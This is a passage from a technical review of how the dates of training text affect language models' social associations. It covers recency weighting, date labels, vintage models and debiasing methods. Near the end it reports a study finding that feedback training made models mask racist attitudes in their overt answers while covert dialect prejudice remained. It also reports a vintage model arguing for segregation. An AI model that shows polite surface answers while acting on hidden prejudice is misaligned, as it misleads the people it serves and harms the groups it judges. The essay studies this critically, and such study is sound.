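$$\text{lag}=d\sum_{a=0}^{\infty}a\,(1-g)\,g^a=\frac{d\,g}{1-g}.$$

Its variance is

$$v\sum_{a=0}^{\infty}(1-g)^2g^{2a}=\frac{v\,(1-g)}{1+g}.$$

A larger $g$ means a longer memory, so the lag grows and the noise shrinks. The expected squared error is the square of the lag plus the variance.

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose the share of "she" among mentions of some job or group changes by one percentage point a year, so $d=0.01$. A share near one half, measured on $n$ independent mentions, has a variance of about $0.25/n$, so a hundred mentions a year give $v=0.0025$ and a single mention gives $v=0.25$. The typical error in the table is the square root of the expected squared error.

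| $g$ | Half-life | Lag | Typical error, 100 mentions a year | Typical error, 1 mention a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | newest year only | 0 | 0.050 | 0.500 |
| 0.60 | 1.4 years | 0.015 | 0.029 | 0.250 |
| 0.89 | 5.9 years | 0.081 | 0.082 | 0.145 |
| 0.95 | 13.5 years | 0.190 | 0.190 | 0.206 |

Setting the derivative of the squared error to zero gives the best $g$ exactly:

$$\frac{g\,(1+g)^2}{(1-g)^3}=\frac{v}{d^2}.$$

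For the frequently mentioned group, the right-hand side is 25 and the best $g$ is about 0.60, which gives a half-life of 1.4 years. For the rarely mentioned group, the right-hand side is 2,500 and the best $g$ is about 0.89, which gives a half-life of six years. With a hundredth as many mentions, the best half-life is only a little more than four times as long.

The shape of the weighting curve hardly matters under steady drift. A window of $W$ years has a lag of $d(W-1)/2$ and a variance of $v/W$, so a four-year window gives the same lag and noise as exponential decay with $g=0.6$. The amount of text per year matters more. If it grows by a quarter each year, an unweighted pool behaves roughly like one with $g=0.8$, a half-life of about three years.

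*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* reports a similar pattern in forecasts of benchmark scores. The latest yearly score predicted a model's next score with about a third less error than the average of all earlier years. With monthly scores, which are presumably noisier, exponential smoothing of past scores predicted the next score better than the latest score alone.

### Rarely mentioned groups

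No single decay rate suits both groups in the table. If a developer applies the 1.4-year half-life to everything, the typical error for the rarely mentioned group is 0.25, so a true share of 50% could easily come out as 25% or 75%. The six-year half-life nearly halves that error but almost triples the error for the commonly mentioned group. Applying a different rate to each group is difficult because an article that mentions both women and Zoroastrians has one date and, in most schemes, one weight.

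Even with its own best setting, the rare group's typical error is about five times the common group's. The text behind its association is eight years old on average, compared with a year and a half for the common group. Only more text about the rare group would reduce both the error and the average age of the text at once.

A web corpus will contain far more than one mention a year of almost any group. With 10,000 independent mentions, the formula would give a half-life well under a year. But mentions are often not independent. A thousand copies of one news agency story provide little more evidence of usage than a single copy, and one crime or court case can account for most of a small group's mentions in a given year. Strong recency weighting would then lead the model to associate the whole group with that event.

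There is no direct evidence on rarely mentioned social groups, but there is some on rarely mentioned facts. Fabre and colleagues asked their chronologically trained model questions about 2024 and scored its answers from 0 to 1 for overlap with the correct ones. The model scored about 0.4 on the most popular tenth of subjects and between 0.10 and 0.15 on the less popular half. All of these subjects came from the most popular fifth of the original list, so the model would probably score lower on more obscure ones.

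A developer could instead extend the window until it contains enough mentions. Li and colleagues did something similar with their test questions, merging months with few questions until each period had at least 500. For an embedding, the developer would keep a separate table of counts for each year and, for each pair of words, add earlier years until there were enough cases. Loss weights that vary from word to word could have a comparable effect in a language model. Either way, the best setting depends on how fast the association is changing, which is hardest to measure for the groups with the fewest mentions.

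### When change is not steady

The derivation assumes that an association moves at a constant speed. If usage changed abruptly $s$ years ago, text from before the change still has a share $g^s$ of the total weight. After three years, that share is 22% for $g=0.6$ and 70% for $g=0.89$. With a four-year window, it would be 25% after three years and zero after four, whereas with exponential weighting it never reaches zero.

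Liu and colleagues compared several methods on 2,000 simulated series for each of three kinds of change. In sudden drift the pattern changes all at once, and in incremental drift it changes little by little from the old to the new. In gradual drift each observation follows either the old pattern or the new one, and the new one becomes more likely over time. Gradual drift is probably closest to how a new word for a group spreads. The figures are average forecasting errors.

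| Method | Sudden | Incremental | Gradual |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data, equal weights | 0.92 | 0.87 | 1.30 |
| All data, linear decay | 0.81 | 0.74 | 1.18 |
| All data, exponential decay | 0.74 | 0.62 | 1.03 |
| Last 200 points, equal weights | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Two models with adjustable shares | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.72 |

All the methods that favoured recent data beat equal weights on the full history, but no single weighting curve was best for every kind of change. Small differences between these results are not very reliable. For sudden drift, exponential decay had an error of 0.84 on the last 200 points and 0.74 on all the data. With a decay of 0.9 per step, anything more than 200 steps old has practically no weight, so something other than the weights must account for that gap.

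The method that clearly performs best in the table combines a model trained on the last 200 points with one trained on all the data, and adjusts how much each contributes based on the error of each forecast. This requires the true value to arrive soon after every forecast. A language model developer doesn't receive such regular corrections about social associations, and would have to measure current usage repeatedly.

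Reversals cause a different problem. Suppose that an association rises at a steady rate for many years, then turns and falls at the same rate. After $s$ years of falling, the weighted average differs from the true value by

$$\frac{d\,g}{1-g}\,\bigl(1-2g^s\bigr).$$

The average starts out too low, is exactly right one half-life after the turn, and then stays too high. A developer who tested it when it was exactly right would find no lag. Liu and colleagues also describe recurring drift, in which an old pattern comes back. In that case, a short half-life has nearly eliminated the text that would have helped.

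An association can also shift because different people are writing. Straat and colleagues distinguish real drift, in which the correct answer changes, from virtual drift, in which only the mix of inputs changes. For example, newspapers might pair "nurse" with "she" 60% of the time and forums 80% of the time. If forums grow from half of the mentions to 90%, the combined share rises from 70% to 78%, although neither source has changed how it writes. Recency weighting will track this shift as readily as it tracks a change in norms.

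Such shifts do occur in web data. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* found that in 2017, when Common Crawl widened its coverage, the number of distinct websites doubled in one training corpus and tripled in two others. In the two corpora that run past 2022, the estimated share of AI-written text was flat until the release of ChatGPT late that year and then rose sharply. AI-written text is a particular problem for recency weighting because it is recent but may carry associations from a model trained on much older text. A short half-life could therefore bring back some of the usage it was meant to reduce.

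Finally, every decay curve needs a date, and both Li and colleagues and Fabre and colleagues used the crawl date, which can be much later than the date of writing. If 30% of the text that a developer treats as new is really old, the "new" part of the nurse example has a share of

$$0.7\times0.6+0.3\times0.9=0.69,$$

and no half-life, however short, will bring the association below 69%. Keeping only the first capture of each page would help, but Li and colleagues removed duplicates only within each month by default, partly because comparing across months can throw out pages in which someone has updated a few important facts.

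Text with no date needs a default weight, and any choice is a guess about its age. Jain and Shenoy's experiments suggest an alternative. One version of their scorer had no access to dates but still gave older photos lower weights on average, evidently because it could detect signs of age in the pictures. A similar scorer for text might work without dates, but it might also give low weights to text by living writers whose style looks old-fashioned.

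## The case for keeping old text and telling the model its date

A developer can train on all the text at full weight and give the model each text's date, instead of using the date to set the text's weight. In the nurse example, the aim is for the model to learn both the old 90% for "she" and the recent 60%, and to use whichever fits the occasion.

The argument for keeping old text and labelling it with its date is that old associations are usually right about their own time and cause trouble only when a program applies them to another. Historical fidelity, meaning how accurately a model represents the language and attitudes of a past period, is therefore worth having, and weighting training text by a short half-life destroys it. But training with dates requires reliable dates, and it helps only if the model uses them.

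### A shared vector and an offset

In the simplest version, from Gillani and Levy, each word has one vector shared across all periods and a separate offset for each period. They shared the vector because data was scarce. If a researcher trains a separate embedding for each decade, text from the 1950s contributes nothing to the vectors for the 1960s, even for a word like "hospital" whose use hardly changed. With a shared vector, text from every decade contributes to the word's representation, and the offset only has to record how each period differed.

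The results on historical American text were mixed. Scores for how close job words lay to female and male words roughly followed women's share of the workforce, except in the early twentieth century. Scores for Asian and white surnames followed neither the workforce figures nor the scores from embeddings trained separately on each decade. Gillani and Levy suspect that some of the Asian surnames were too rare in any one decade to move their offsets far.

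A simplified calculation shows why the shared part tends to win. Training penalises the squared length of every vector. Suppose that the best vector for a word is the same, $v$, in each of the $T$ decades in which the word occurs. Any shared part $\gamma$ and offset $\beta$ that add up to $v$ predict the text equally well, so the penalty alone decides between them:

$$\min\ \lVert\gamma\rVert^2+T\lVert\beta\rVert^2\ \text{ with }\ \gamma+\beta=v\quad\Rightarrow\quad \gamma=\frac{T}{T+1}\,v,\qquad \beta=\frac{1}{T+1}\,v.$$

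The penalty applies to the shared part only once, so a word that occurs only in the last four decades ends up with four fifths of its vector there. No text adjusts the word's offset for 1910, so that offset stays close to its small starting value. The 1910 vector for "computer" is therefore roughly the modern one, made a little shorter. Cosine similarity ignores length, so "internet" appears as a neighbour of "computer" in 1910.

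Something similar happens when usage did change. As a rough rule, a period with $n$ mentions keeps a fraction $n/(n+k)$ of its true difference from the shared value, where $k$ grows with the penalty. If $k=100$, the shared figure is 84% and the recent one is 60%, the model's estimate for the present is about 60% with 10,000 recent mentions and about 82% with ten. For a rarely mentioned group, a short half-life makes the estimate erratic, while a shared part makes it stable but out of date.

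Pooling may still be better when each period has very little text. Gillani and Levy also used a month of American talk radio from 2018, with a median of 4 million words a day, compared with 22 million a decade in the earlier work on separate embeddings. Separate daily embeddings mostly implied that speakers did not describe refugees as outsiders. The pooled version implied that they did so every day, which Gillani and Levy find more plausible because talk radio is popular with conservatives. But they had no independent measure to check this against, and a strong shared part would tend to give every day the same sign, correct or not.

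### A date in front of the text

A language model can take the date as part of its input. *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* tried this in 2021 with T5, a family of Google models that fill gaps in text. The researchers put a string such as "year: 2014" in front of sentences from news articles and trained the model to restore missing names and dates. The model learned $P(y\mid x,t)$ instead of $P(y\mid x)$, where $y$ is the missing text, $x$ the rest of the sentence and $t$ the year.

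The experiment compared the dated model with one trained on the same articles without dates, and with a set of nine models that each specialised in one year. The articles were from 2010 to 2018. One test asked for facts that change, such as a footballer's team, and scored the answers from 0 to 100 for overlap with the correct ones. Another measured perplexity on news, which is how badly a model predicts the text, so lower is better.

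| Training | Facts, 2010–18 | Facts, 2019–20 | Perplexity, 2010–18 | Perplexity, 2019–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dates | 28.1 | 19.8 | 11.7 | 14.4 |
| One model per year | 28.5 | 21.8 | 13.6 | 23.3 |
| Date prefix | 29.6 | 22.2 | 11.3 | 13.6 |

The model trained with date prefixes did best on every measure tested, though only slightly better than the undated model. For example, when asked what position Theresa May held in 2014, the undated model answered prime minister, a job she took up two years later, while the dated model correctly answered home secretary. The specialised models predicted later news badly because each had learned mostly from a single year, a problem that date labels avoid.

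Only 3.9% of the news sentences mentioned a year between 2010 and 2018, so the prefix supplied a date that nearly all of them lacked. The prefix helped larger models more. On the fact test, it made no real difference at 110 million parameters but added 1.6 points at 770 million and 2.1 at 11 billion. Widening the training period from nine years to fifteen reduced its advantage on news from 1.5 points to 1.3, and the researchers concluded that longer periods require larger models. Current models are far larger, but a corpus that includes Victorian novels also covers far more than fifteen years.

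None of these tests involved social associations, which differ considerably from facts. Britain had only one home secretary at a time, but how often writers pair "nurse" with "she" is a proportion that drifts slowly and varies among people writing in the same year. A dated model could learn a proportion for every year, and the training objective would reward it for doing so, but correcting an estimate from 84% to 60% improves prediction only slightly compared with getting a name right.

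Duderstadt and Helm (2026), in *A Model of the Language Process*, note that most large language models still learn from text without explicit dates. Wrong dates could also be worse than none. If texts were labelled with the date they were crawled, the model would learn a newly uploaded Victorian novel's view of women as a present-day view.

### Separate models for separate periods

The most thorough way to separate periods is to train each model only on text from its own period. Drinkall, Rahimikia and colleagues (2024), in *Time Machine GPT*, trained one small model for each year from 2011 to 2022. They trained each model on Wikipedia as it stood on 31 December of its year and on the previous five years of news. They also used recency weighting, sampling newer articles more often within those five years.

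As a shortcut, Drinkall and colleagues also took the finished 2022 model and trained it further on a billion tokens of older text. The adapted models still predicted the names of future national leaders too well, and those adapted to pre-pandemic text gave "COVID-19" a higher probability than models trained only on text from that time did. The further training had shifted the model toward one period without removing what it had learned from others. If social associations behave like names and events, further training on recent text might also leave old associations in place, though the researchers did not test any social associations.

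A newer series, *DatedGPT* (2026), consists of twelve models of 1.3 billion parameters with cutoffs from 2013 to 2024, designed to keep knowledge of later events from spoiling tests of prediction. A cutoff excludes only later text, so the 2024 model's training data can include text from any earlier date, and its associations still mix periods. *TiMoE* (2025) comes closer to separating periods by training small expert models on separate slices of time and blending their predictions according to the date. The blend did slightly worse than an ordinary model on eight standard benchmarks. The slices are also based on when text was collected, so they can still contain much older writing.

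### talkie and TypewriterLM

Researchers have recently pushed the cutoff back a century with vintage models, which are language models trained only on text from before a chosen historical date. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe one with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, the public domain cutoff in the United States at the time. The text comes from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law.

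Levine and colleagues want to know how well a language model can anticipate events and inventions after its cutoff, and whether it can learn things that its training text cannot contain, such as programming in Python. Their model managed a few one-line programs after seeing examples. They also ask how much of what researchers believe about language models applies only to models trained on the web, as nearly all others are. They were not aiming to correct modern bias. For comparison, they trained a twin with the same design on modern web text. The twin did better on standard tests, but removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 closed about half of the gap in knowledge.

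In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) present TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters trained on a corpus of 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913. Almost 98% of that corpus consists of books from Harvard's library. They offer the model for research on the language, culture and values of the period, and for historical questions whose outcomes are already in a modern model's training data.

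Some text from after the cutoff date gets into both models' training data. When asked about the president in 1936, talkie gave an answer that included Franklin Roosevelt and some of his New Deal laws. TypewriterLM produced answers about the foundation of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced those two answers to library catalogues, which may list every volume of a journal under the year of its first issue, so a volume from the 1960s can pass a filter with a 1913 cutoff if the journal began early enough. Modern ownership stamps and editors' notes also let in smaller amounts of later text.

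Post-training also introduces modern habits of language when a developer uses a modern AI model to write or rate example answers. Luo and colleagues limited answers to words from an old source passage and a short list of function words, but Anthropic's Claude Opus still wrote the questions for the first thousand examples, which people then checked.

Measured leakage is low. In a test of 1,744 historical events, no vintage model showed knowledge of more than 0.9% of the events after its cutoff, even under the looser of two marking schemes. But TypewriterLM recalled at most about 20% of the events before its cutoff under that scheme, so the test could miss a good deal of leaked text. Leaked social values are even harder to detect. Luo and colleagues say their test cannot catch them, because someone would have to prompt for particular answers and judge each one. The journal volume behind the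 Civil Rights Act answer presumably contained the racial vocabulary of the 1960s as well as the fact.

### Whose past?

Vintage models reproduce the prejudices in their training text. Luo and colleagues say that TypewriterLM reflects "one possible 1913 worldview", may produce content that modern readers find offensive, and will get warnings and guardrails in future releases. The dispute over talkie has been sharper. *The Archive is Not a Toy* (Polay, Farr and Jack, July 2026) reports that talkie, when asked whether it would let a Black professor teach its child, refused and argued for segregation. The paper also says that talkie's makers described training such answers away as putting a thumb on the scale. After the release, the makers added a filter that hides flagged answers behind a button marked "Show it anyway".

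Polay and colleagues, two doctoral students in history and one in computer science, answer that the makers had already favoured some views over others when they chose the text. Most people in 1930 published nothing, libraries have not digitised much of what was printed, and nobody has transcribed most digitised handwritten sources. They argue that what remains is probably dominated by white, male and elite writers, and that talkie "speaks confidently for the past" in those writers' voice. A casual user who reads that a woman is "inferior to a man intellectually" may assume everyone believed it. Historians have spent decades recovering other views by reading such documents critically, for instance by using colonial ledgers to trace the lives of enslaved people, but a model that continues the text does not read it critically.

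This is hard to dispute as a point about evidence. A model could match its corpus perfectly and still misrepresent the society that produced it. TypewriterLM's corpus includes the proceedings of the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, where servants and labourers testified in large numbers, but the proceedings make up 0.07% of its tokens. The makers' reluctance to add guardrails is easier to defend, since training the model to avoid racist answers would hide a prejudice that is in the record without adding any of the missing perspectives. Polay and colleagues themselves suggest that an accurate warning would tell users how narrow the perspective is.

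Benjamin Breen, a historian who tested talkie before its release, makes a more limited claim for such models in Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* He writes that they can help a historian explore the "mental furniture" of a period's writers: the authorities they cite, the words that come readily to them and what they assert without argument. But they cannot replace the sources or give access to anyone's inner life. On this view, an elite bias in the text is part of what the historian is studying, as long as nobody treats the writers as representative of the population. Breen also proposes post-training on court records and building simulated characters from wills and parish registers, which would bring in more ordinary people. Polay and colleagues would reply that the sources needed for anything close to the full archive do not exist in machine-readable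 form.

Breen's own tests show another weakness. He asked talkie what year it was 100 times, and the median answer was around 1860. In one reply, talkie said that James Buchanan was president and that Abraham Lincoln was expected to succeed him. When Breen asked 70 copies about their age, profession and home, they were overwhelmingly male and surprisingly often from London. This may be partly because talkie learned to converse from etiquette manuals and letter-writing guides, one of them from 1859. A 1930 cutoff excludes later text but does not separate 1860 from 1925, so a vintage model still pools different periods within its range, as any other model does.

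The archive objection matters less to someone who only wants a model with current associations. A model trained without dates learns from the same elite print and mixes it into its associations about the present, whereas one trained with dates would at least confine it to answers about the past. The objection limits what a user can conclude from those answers.

### Can one model serve both past and present?

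If a model can hold only one set of associations, a developer must choose between representing the past well and representing the present well. *Chronologic*, the benchmark from Underwood and colleagues (September 2026), offers some evidence on whether models are limited in this way. Its questions come from 187 texts, and the researchers added books by women, the autobiography of a formerly enslaved man and English-language works published in cities such as Bombay and Tokyo. Some tasks ask for a missing phrase or sentence. Others test period knowledge, or whether a model declines a question that nobody could have answered at the time. The hardest require a new passage or a line of dialogue. One of these asks how important the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India, as an Indian nationalist historian would have answered in 1922. The real answer credits Indians,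 while one of the wrong answers, taken from a colonial government report of 1882, credits Macaulay.

Underwood and colleagues score the models in two ways. Where they have access to a model's probabilities, they check whether it gives the authentic answer a higher probability than the wrong ones. Otherwise, the model writes its own answer and a Claude model grades it. For the harder questions, the Claude model compares the answer with several good and bad ones, on a scale where authentic answers average 90. Human readers agreed with the rankings 69% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other.

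Date fidelity is a separate score for style. A program trained on dated passages estimates when a text was written, and the researchers rank that estimate among those for authentic passages of similar length from within ten years of the target. If the model's prose were indistinguishable from the real thing, its ranks would spread evenly between 0 and 1. Let $W$ be the average distance between the actual spread and an even one, and $W_0$ the distance that authentic passages typically show by chance. The score is

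$$f=100\left(1-\frac{\max(0,\,W-W_0)}{0.5-W_0}\right).$$

If a model's every answer looked more modern than all the authentic passages, the model would have a $W$ of 0.5 and score 0. If $W_0$ were 0.02, for example, a $W$ of 0.14 would give a score of 75.

| Model | New passages | Knowledge | Date fidelity | Average date error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, base version | 12.6 | 20.3 | 54.4 | 30 years too late |
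| talkie, chat version | 32.9 | 22.6 | 87.7 | 13 years too late |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13.2 | 25.5 | 4.8 | 105 years too late |
| Qwen2.5 72B, chat version | 20.2 | 50.2 | 13.8 | 84 years too late |
| Gemini 3.7 flash | 60.9 | 98.2 | 76.7 | 15 years too late |
| Kimi K3 | 66.6 | 94.4 | 94.8 | 7 years too late |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.4 | 96.1 | 99.3 | 4 years too late |

The general-purpose models Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra, made for present-day users, imitated the period's style better than a model trained only on text from that period, and their answers were far more suitable. So a developer can get a model to write convincingly in the style of 1880 without removing modern text from its training data or building a separate model. This ability is recent, since even the larger of the two older Qwen2.5 models wrote prose that seemed 84 years too modern.

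Some of talkie's disadvantage comes from its size and simple post-training, and the probability test gives a different ranking. The base version of talkie picked the authentic passage in 24.9% of the writing tasks, against 13.6% for a model of the same design trained on web text and 8.8% for Qwen2.5 72B. Training on historical text therefore made authentic historical wording more probable. Underwood and colleagues point out that free writing shows that a model can produce one acceptable answer, perhaps after long reasoning, while probabilities show whether it has learned how common different answers were. The probability test is more relevant to social associations because they are a matter of how common things are. Specialised models still lead on this test, but no model does well enough for research.

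*Chronologic* also tests only half of the supposed trade-off, because none of its questions test what a model assumes when it is given no description of the period. A model could imitate 1884 perfectly on request and still assume the pooled 84% when a user mentions a nurse today. Nobody outside the companies knows how GPT-6 Astra's training weighted old text, so that model's score cannot show how heavily training can favour recent text before a model loses its ability to imitate the past.

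### Why style is a poor guide to attitudes

The dating program responds to wording. Underwood and colleagues give the example of a modern model that calls the heart's contraction the "primary driver" of blood flow, a phrase that was rare before 1960, where a medical textbook of 1888 has "the real cause". Substituting the older phrase makes a sentence look older without changing what it implies about women or any other group. An authentic feminist pamphlet from 1890, meanwhile, might sound much less "Victorian" than a parody of a vicar.

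Training on period text can improve some of a model's scores while lowering others. Further training of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on such text raised its date fidelity from 65.8 to 98.9, the second-highest figure in the study. Its new passages also improved, but its score for filling in missing text fell from 65.6 to 38.9 and its knowledge score from 68.9 to 62.7. A ranking based on style alone would have placed it among the best guides to the period despite these declines.

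The score for new passages comes closer to measuring attitudes, because the judge considers whether the answer could plausibly have come from an Anglican clergyman or a Quaker periodical. But the judge does not measure how strongly a model links a group with a trait. Underwood and colleagues outline an experiment that could. A researcher would take pieces of advice from a conduct book of 1910, vary the date, country and genre in the description, and record how the probability of each piece changes. Researchers could do the same with sentences about nurses, immigrants or the poor, using the current year as one of the dates. Underwood and colleagues judge that no model they tested is yet reliable enough for their experiment.

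### Telling a finished model what year it is

Most developers would prefer to add a date to a model they already have. The current-year study by van Adrichem and colleagues (August 2026) suggests that doing so may change what the model states more than its associations. They distinguish the declarative year, which a model gives when asked for the current year, from the associative year, at which its verbs change tense.

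The associative year and the declarative year arise at different stages of training. In OLMo 2, an open model, the associative year came from pretraining and shifted forward by two years when the developers switched to a second, more selective body of text. It roughly followed how often each year appeared with each tense in that text. The declarative year hardly existed before post-training. Until then, the smaller OLMo 2 model's answers to ten versions of the question varied with a standard deviation of 15 years, and after post-training every answer was 2023.

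Van Adrichem and colleagues then tried to move both years in the smaller model. For every method except prompting, they used eight target years between 1988 and 2223.

| Method | Declarative year | Associative year |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the year in the standing instructions | Correct for 94.6% of 351 targets | Correct for 1.7% |
| Fine-tuning on text with all years shifted | Within one year for all eight | Correct for one, within three years for two more |
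| Editing the parameters behind the stated year | Correct for all eight | Stayed between 2020 and 2023 |
| Editing the parameters that link years to tenses | Stayed at 2022 or 2023 | Within six years for all eight |

With the instruction, the associative year stayed between 2019 and 2030 whatever the target, so the misses were large. Larger models did not reliably do better. The largest Qwen3.5 model had the best result, but Google's Gemma 3 did better at 4 billion parameters than at 27 billion.

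Verb tense is not a social attitude, but a model learns both from which words occur together, so the result may also apply to attitudes. A model told that the year is 2026 might describe current norms correctly when asked and still complete an ordinary sentence about a nurse with the old pronoun. This seems to conflict with *Chronologic*, where descriptions of the context clearly changed what models wrote, but the tasks differ. In *Chronologic*, models imitate a period, often after reasoning about it, while van Adrichem and colleagues looked at the next word of a plain sentence.

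The study is weaker evidence against putting dates into training from the start. The model that reliably repeated the year had learned from examples whose instructions all gave the same year, 2023, so its training never rewarded it for writing differently when the date changed. A date prefix on every training text would. Nobody seems to have given the tense test to a model trained with date prefixes, or measured whether the prefix changes such a model's social associations. Of the methods van Adrichem and colleagues tried, only directly editing the link between years and tenses moved the associative year for every target.

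## The case for correcting associations directly

Recency weighting and date labels both fit a model to what people wrote. If either worked perfectly in the nurse example, the model would link "nurse" with "she" 60% of the time today, because recent writers do. It would also learn whatever recent writers imply about immigrants or old people.

The case for correcting associations directly is that recent text contains present-day bias, so it is not a standard of fairness. Norms can also move backwards, and negative associations with some groups have risen in recent books, so favouring recent text more strongly could make a model's associations worse. On this view, a developer should choose the associations a model ought to have and train for them, whatever the date of the text. This requires a method that changes the associations themselves, and someone with a good claim to choose them.

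### Removing a gender direction

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, introduced the best-known method for static embeddings. They worked on the Google News vectors that the news-tagging program also used. They took ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he" or "mother" and "father", subtracted one vector of each pair from the other, and computed the direction that the ten differences had most in common. Call this direction $g$ and give it length 1. The method "neutralises" a word by subtracting the part of its vector that lies along $g$ and rescaling the rest to length 1:

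$$\vec w'=\frac{\vec w-(\vec w\cdot g)\,g}{\lVert\vec w-(\vec w\cdot g)\,g\rVert}.$$

In this invented example, the first number is the gender direction, and the other two stand roughly for caring and building. (Dimensions in a real embedding have no such labels.)

| Word | Before | After | Cosine with "nurse" before | Cosine with "nurse" after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
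| nanny | (0.6, 0.768, 0.224) | (0, 0.96, 0.28) | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| carpenter | (−0.6, 0.224, 0.768) | (0, 0.28, 0.96) | −0.18 | 0.28 |
| engineer | (−0.6, 0, 0.8) | (0, 0, 1) | −0.36 | 0 |

If "she" is (1, 0, 0) and "he" is (−1, 0, 0), neutralising "nurse" changes its cosines with them from 0.6 and −0.6 to 0. The real vectors for "she" and "he" also differ in ways unrelated to gender, so a further step, "equalising", adjusts each such pair until both words are equally far from every neutralised word. This can remove distinctions that a program needs. For example, English speakers "grandfather" a regulation but never "grandmother" one, and equalising the pair removes that difference. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore also offer a softer version, with a setting that balances removing bias against staying close to the original vectors.

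The method is meant to remove the association entirely, which would match neither old nor recent usage. To match present usage, a developer would have to leave part of the gender component in place, and would need recent text to know how much. Someone also has to list the words to neutralise, since "queen" and "brother" should keep their gender.

### What the projection leaves behind

In the table, "nanny" is still the nearest word to "nurse" after the correction. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, found the same thing in real embeddings. They took the 500 words that leaned most toward "she" in the original vectors and the 500 that leaned most toward "he", and had a program sort them into two clusters using only the corrected vectors. The clusters matched the original genders with 92.5% accuracy, down from 99.9% before the correction. They also trained a classifier on 1,000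 strongly gendered words and tested it on 4,000 others, and it recovered the original gender 88.9% of the time. Another method, which trains GloVe to collect gender in one coordinate and then drops that coordinate, did worse, with 96.5% recovered.

The subtraction changes how close a word is to "she" and "he" but hardly changes how close it is to other words. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it stays near "receptionist" and "caregiver". The gender association therefore survives through neighbouring words, as the experiment with the months of the year suggested an association could. Gonen and Goldberg worry that a program screening job applications could learn to favour words in the male cluster without using any openly gendered word.

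Bolukbasi and colleagues had anticipated part of this critique. They had described "indirect bias", in which, for example, "receptionist" lies much closer to "softball" than to "football", and had attributed about two thirds of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball" to gender. After their correction, "receptionist" and "waitress" were no longer among the five occupations closest to "softball", and "infielder" was, so the projection evidently removes some indirect bias.

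Recovering gender from a vector also doesn't prove prejudice. The most female words in the clustering test included "breastfeeding" and the most male included "training camp", and a program can tell those apart by topic. No method could erase every clue to gender without erasing much of what the words mean. The result for professions is harder to explain this way, because the number of male-leaning neighbours of a job word still had a correlation of 0.61 with the job's original bias after the correction, compared with 0.75 before.

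Counterfactual data augmentation changes the training text instead of the vectors. For each sentence that mentions a group, the developer adds a copy with the group swapped, so "the nurse said she was tired" gains a twin with "he". If "she" has 84% of the original mentions, it has 16% of the swapped ones, and the combined share is

$$\frac{0.84+0.16}{2}=0.5,$$

whatever the starting figure. The copies cost historical fidelity, since a swapped memoir of a Victorian hospital is poor evidence about Victorian nursing. Swapping also needs a neat list of counterparts, and many of the cues that reveal a person's group have none.

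### Overt and covert associations

Dialect is one of those cues, and the one on which researchers have most closely tested post-training, the usual way of correcting current models. Post-training probably explains why chat models replace gendered job titles with neutral ones, as an earlier section described. But people who rate a model's answers mostly see what it writes when a group is the subject, so the training might change those answers without changing the underlying associations.

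Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, a study that *Nature* published later that year, tested this on twelve models, all now superseded. They took 2,019 tweets in African American English, a dialect with its own regular grammar, and paired each with a translation into standard American English. One tweet has "they be feelin too real" where the translation has "they feel too real". They put each version into prompts such as "A person who says … tends to be" and compared the probabilities of the adjectives that could follow. For an adjective $x$, with $a_i$ the prompt containing tweet $i$ and $s_i$ the prompt containing its translation, the association score is

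$$q(x)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{p(x\mid a_i)}{p(x\mid s_i)}.$$

A positive score means the adjective is more strongly associated with the dialect. The prompts never mention race, so Hofmann and colleagues call these associations covert. To measure overt associations, they asked about African Americans explicitly.

They compared both with American surveys from 1933, 1951, 1969 and 2012, in which people chose the traits they thought typical of various groups.

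| Source | Five strongest traits |
|---|---|
| Survey, 1933 | lazy, ignorant, musical, religious, stupid |
| Survey, 2012 | loud, loyal, musical, religious, aggressive |
| GPT-2, dialect only | dirty, stupid, rude, ignorant, lazy |
| GPT-4, dialect only | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |
| GPT-4, group named | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant |

Averaged over the models, the covert associations agreed most with the 1933 survey and less with each later one, and their agreement with the 2012 survey was close to chance. The overt associations showed the opposite trend. The dialect also affected the models' hypothetical decisions. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had written, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who wrote in the dialect and 62.1% of those who wrote in standard English.

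The resemblance to 1933 is weak evidence that old text caused the models' associations, even though it looks striking. The models learned mainly from web pages, and Hofmann and colleagues point to online parodies of Black speech as a likely source. The surveys asked about a named group, and people in 2012 may have given more polite answers than people in 1933. It would be fairer to compare the models with how people now react to the dialect itself. In a 2022 experiment that Hofmann and colleagues cite, listeners judged a Black speaker giving an alibi as more criminal and less trustworthy when he used the dialect. So the models may have learned a prejudice that is current but seldom stated openly, and a shorter half-life would not remove it. The resemblance to 1933 is also clearest in the older models. Of GPT-4's five covert traits, one is on the 1933 list and two are on the 2012 list.

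Hofmann and colleagues studied the effect of training on human feedback by comparing GPT-3 with its successor, GPT-3.5, which had this training. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average favourability of the overt traits rose from −0.22 to 1.05. For the covert traits it went from −1.15 to −1.03, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They concluded that the training teaches models to mask racist attitudes. But they compared only one pair of models, which may also have differed in other ways.

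### Do the results hold for newer models?

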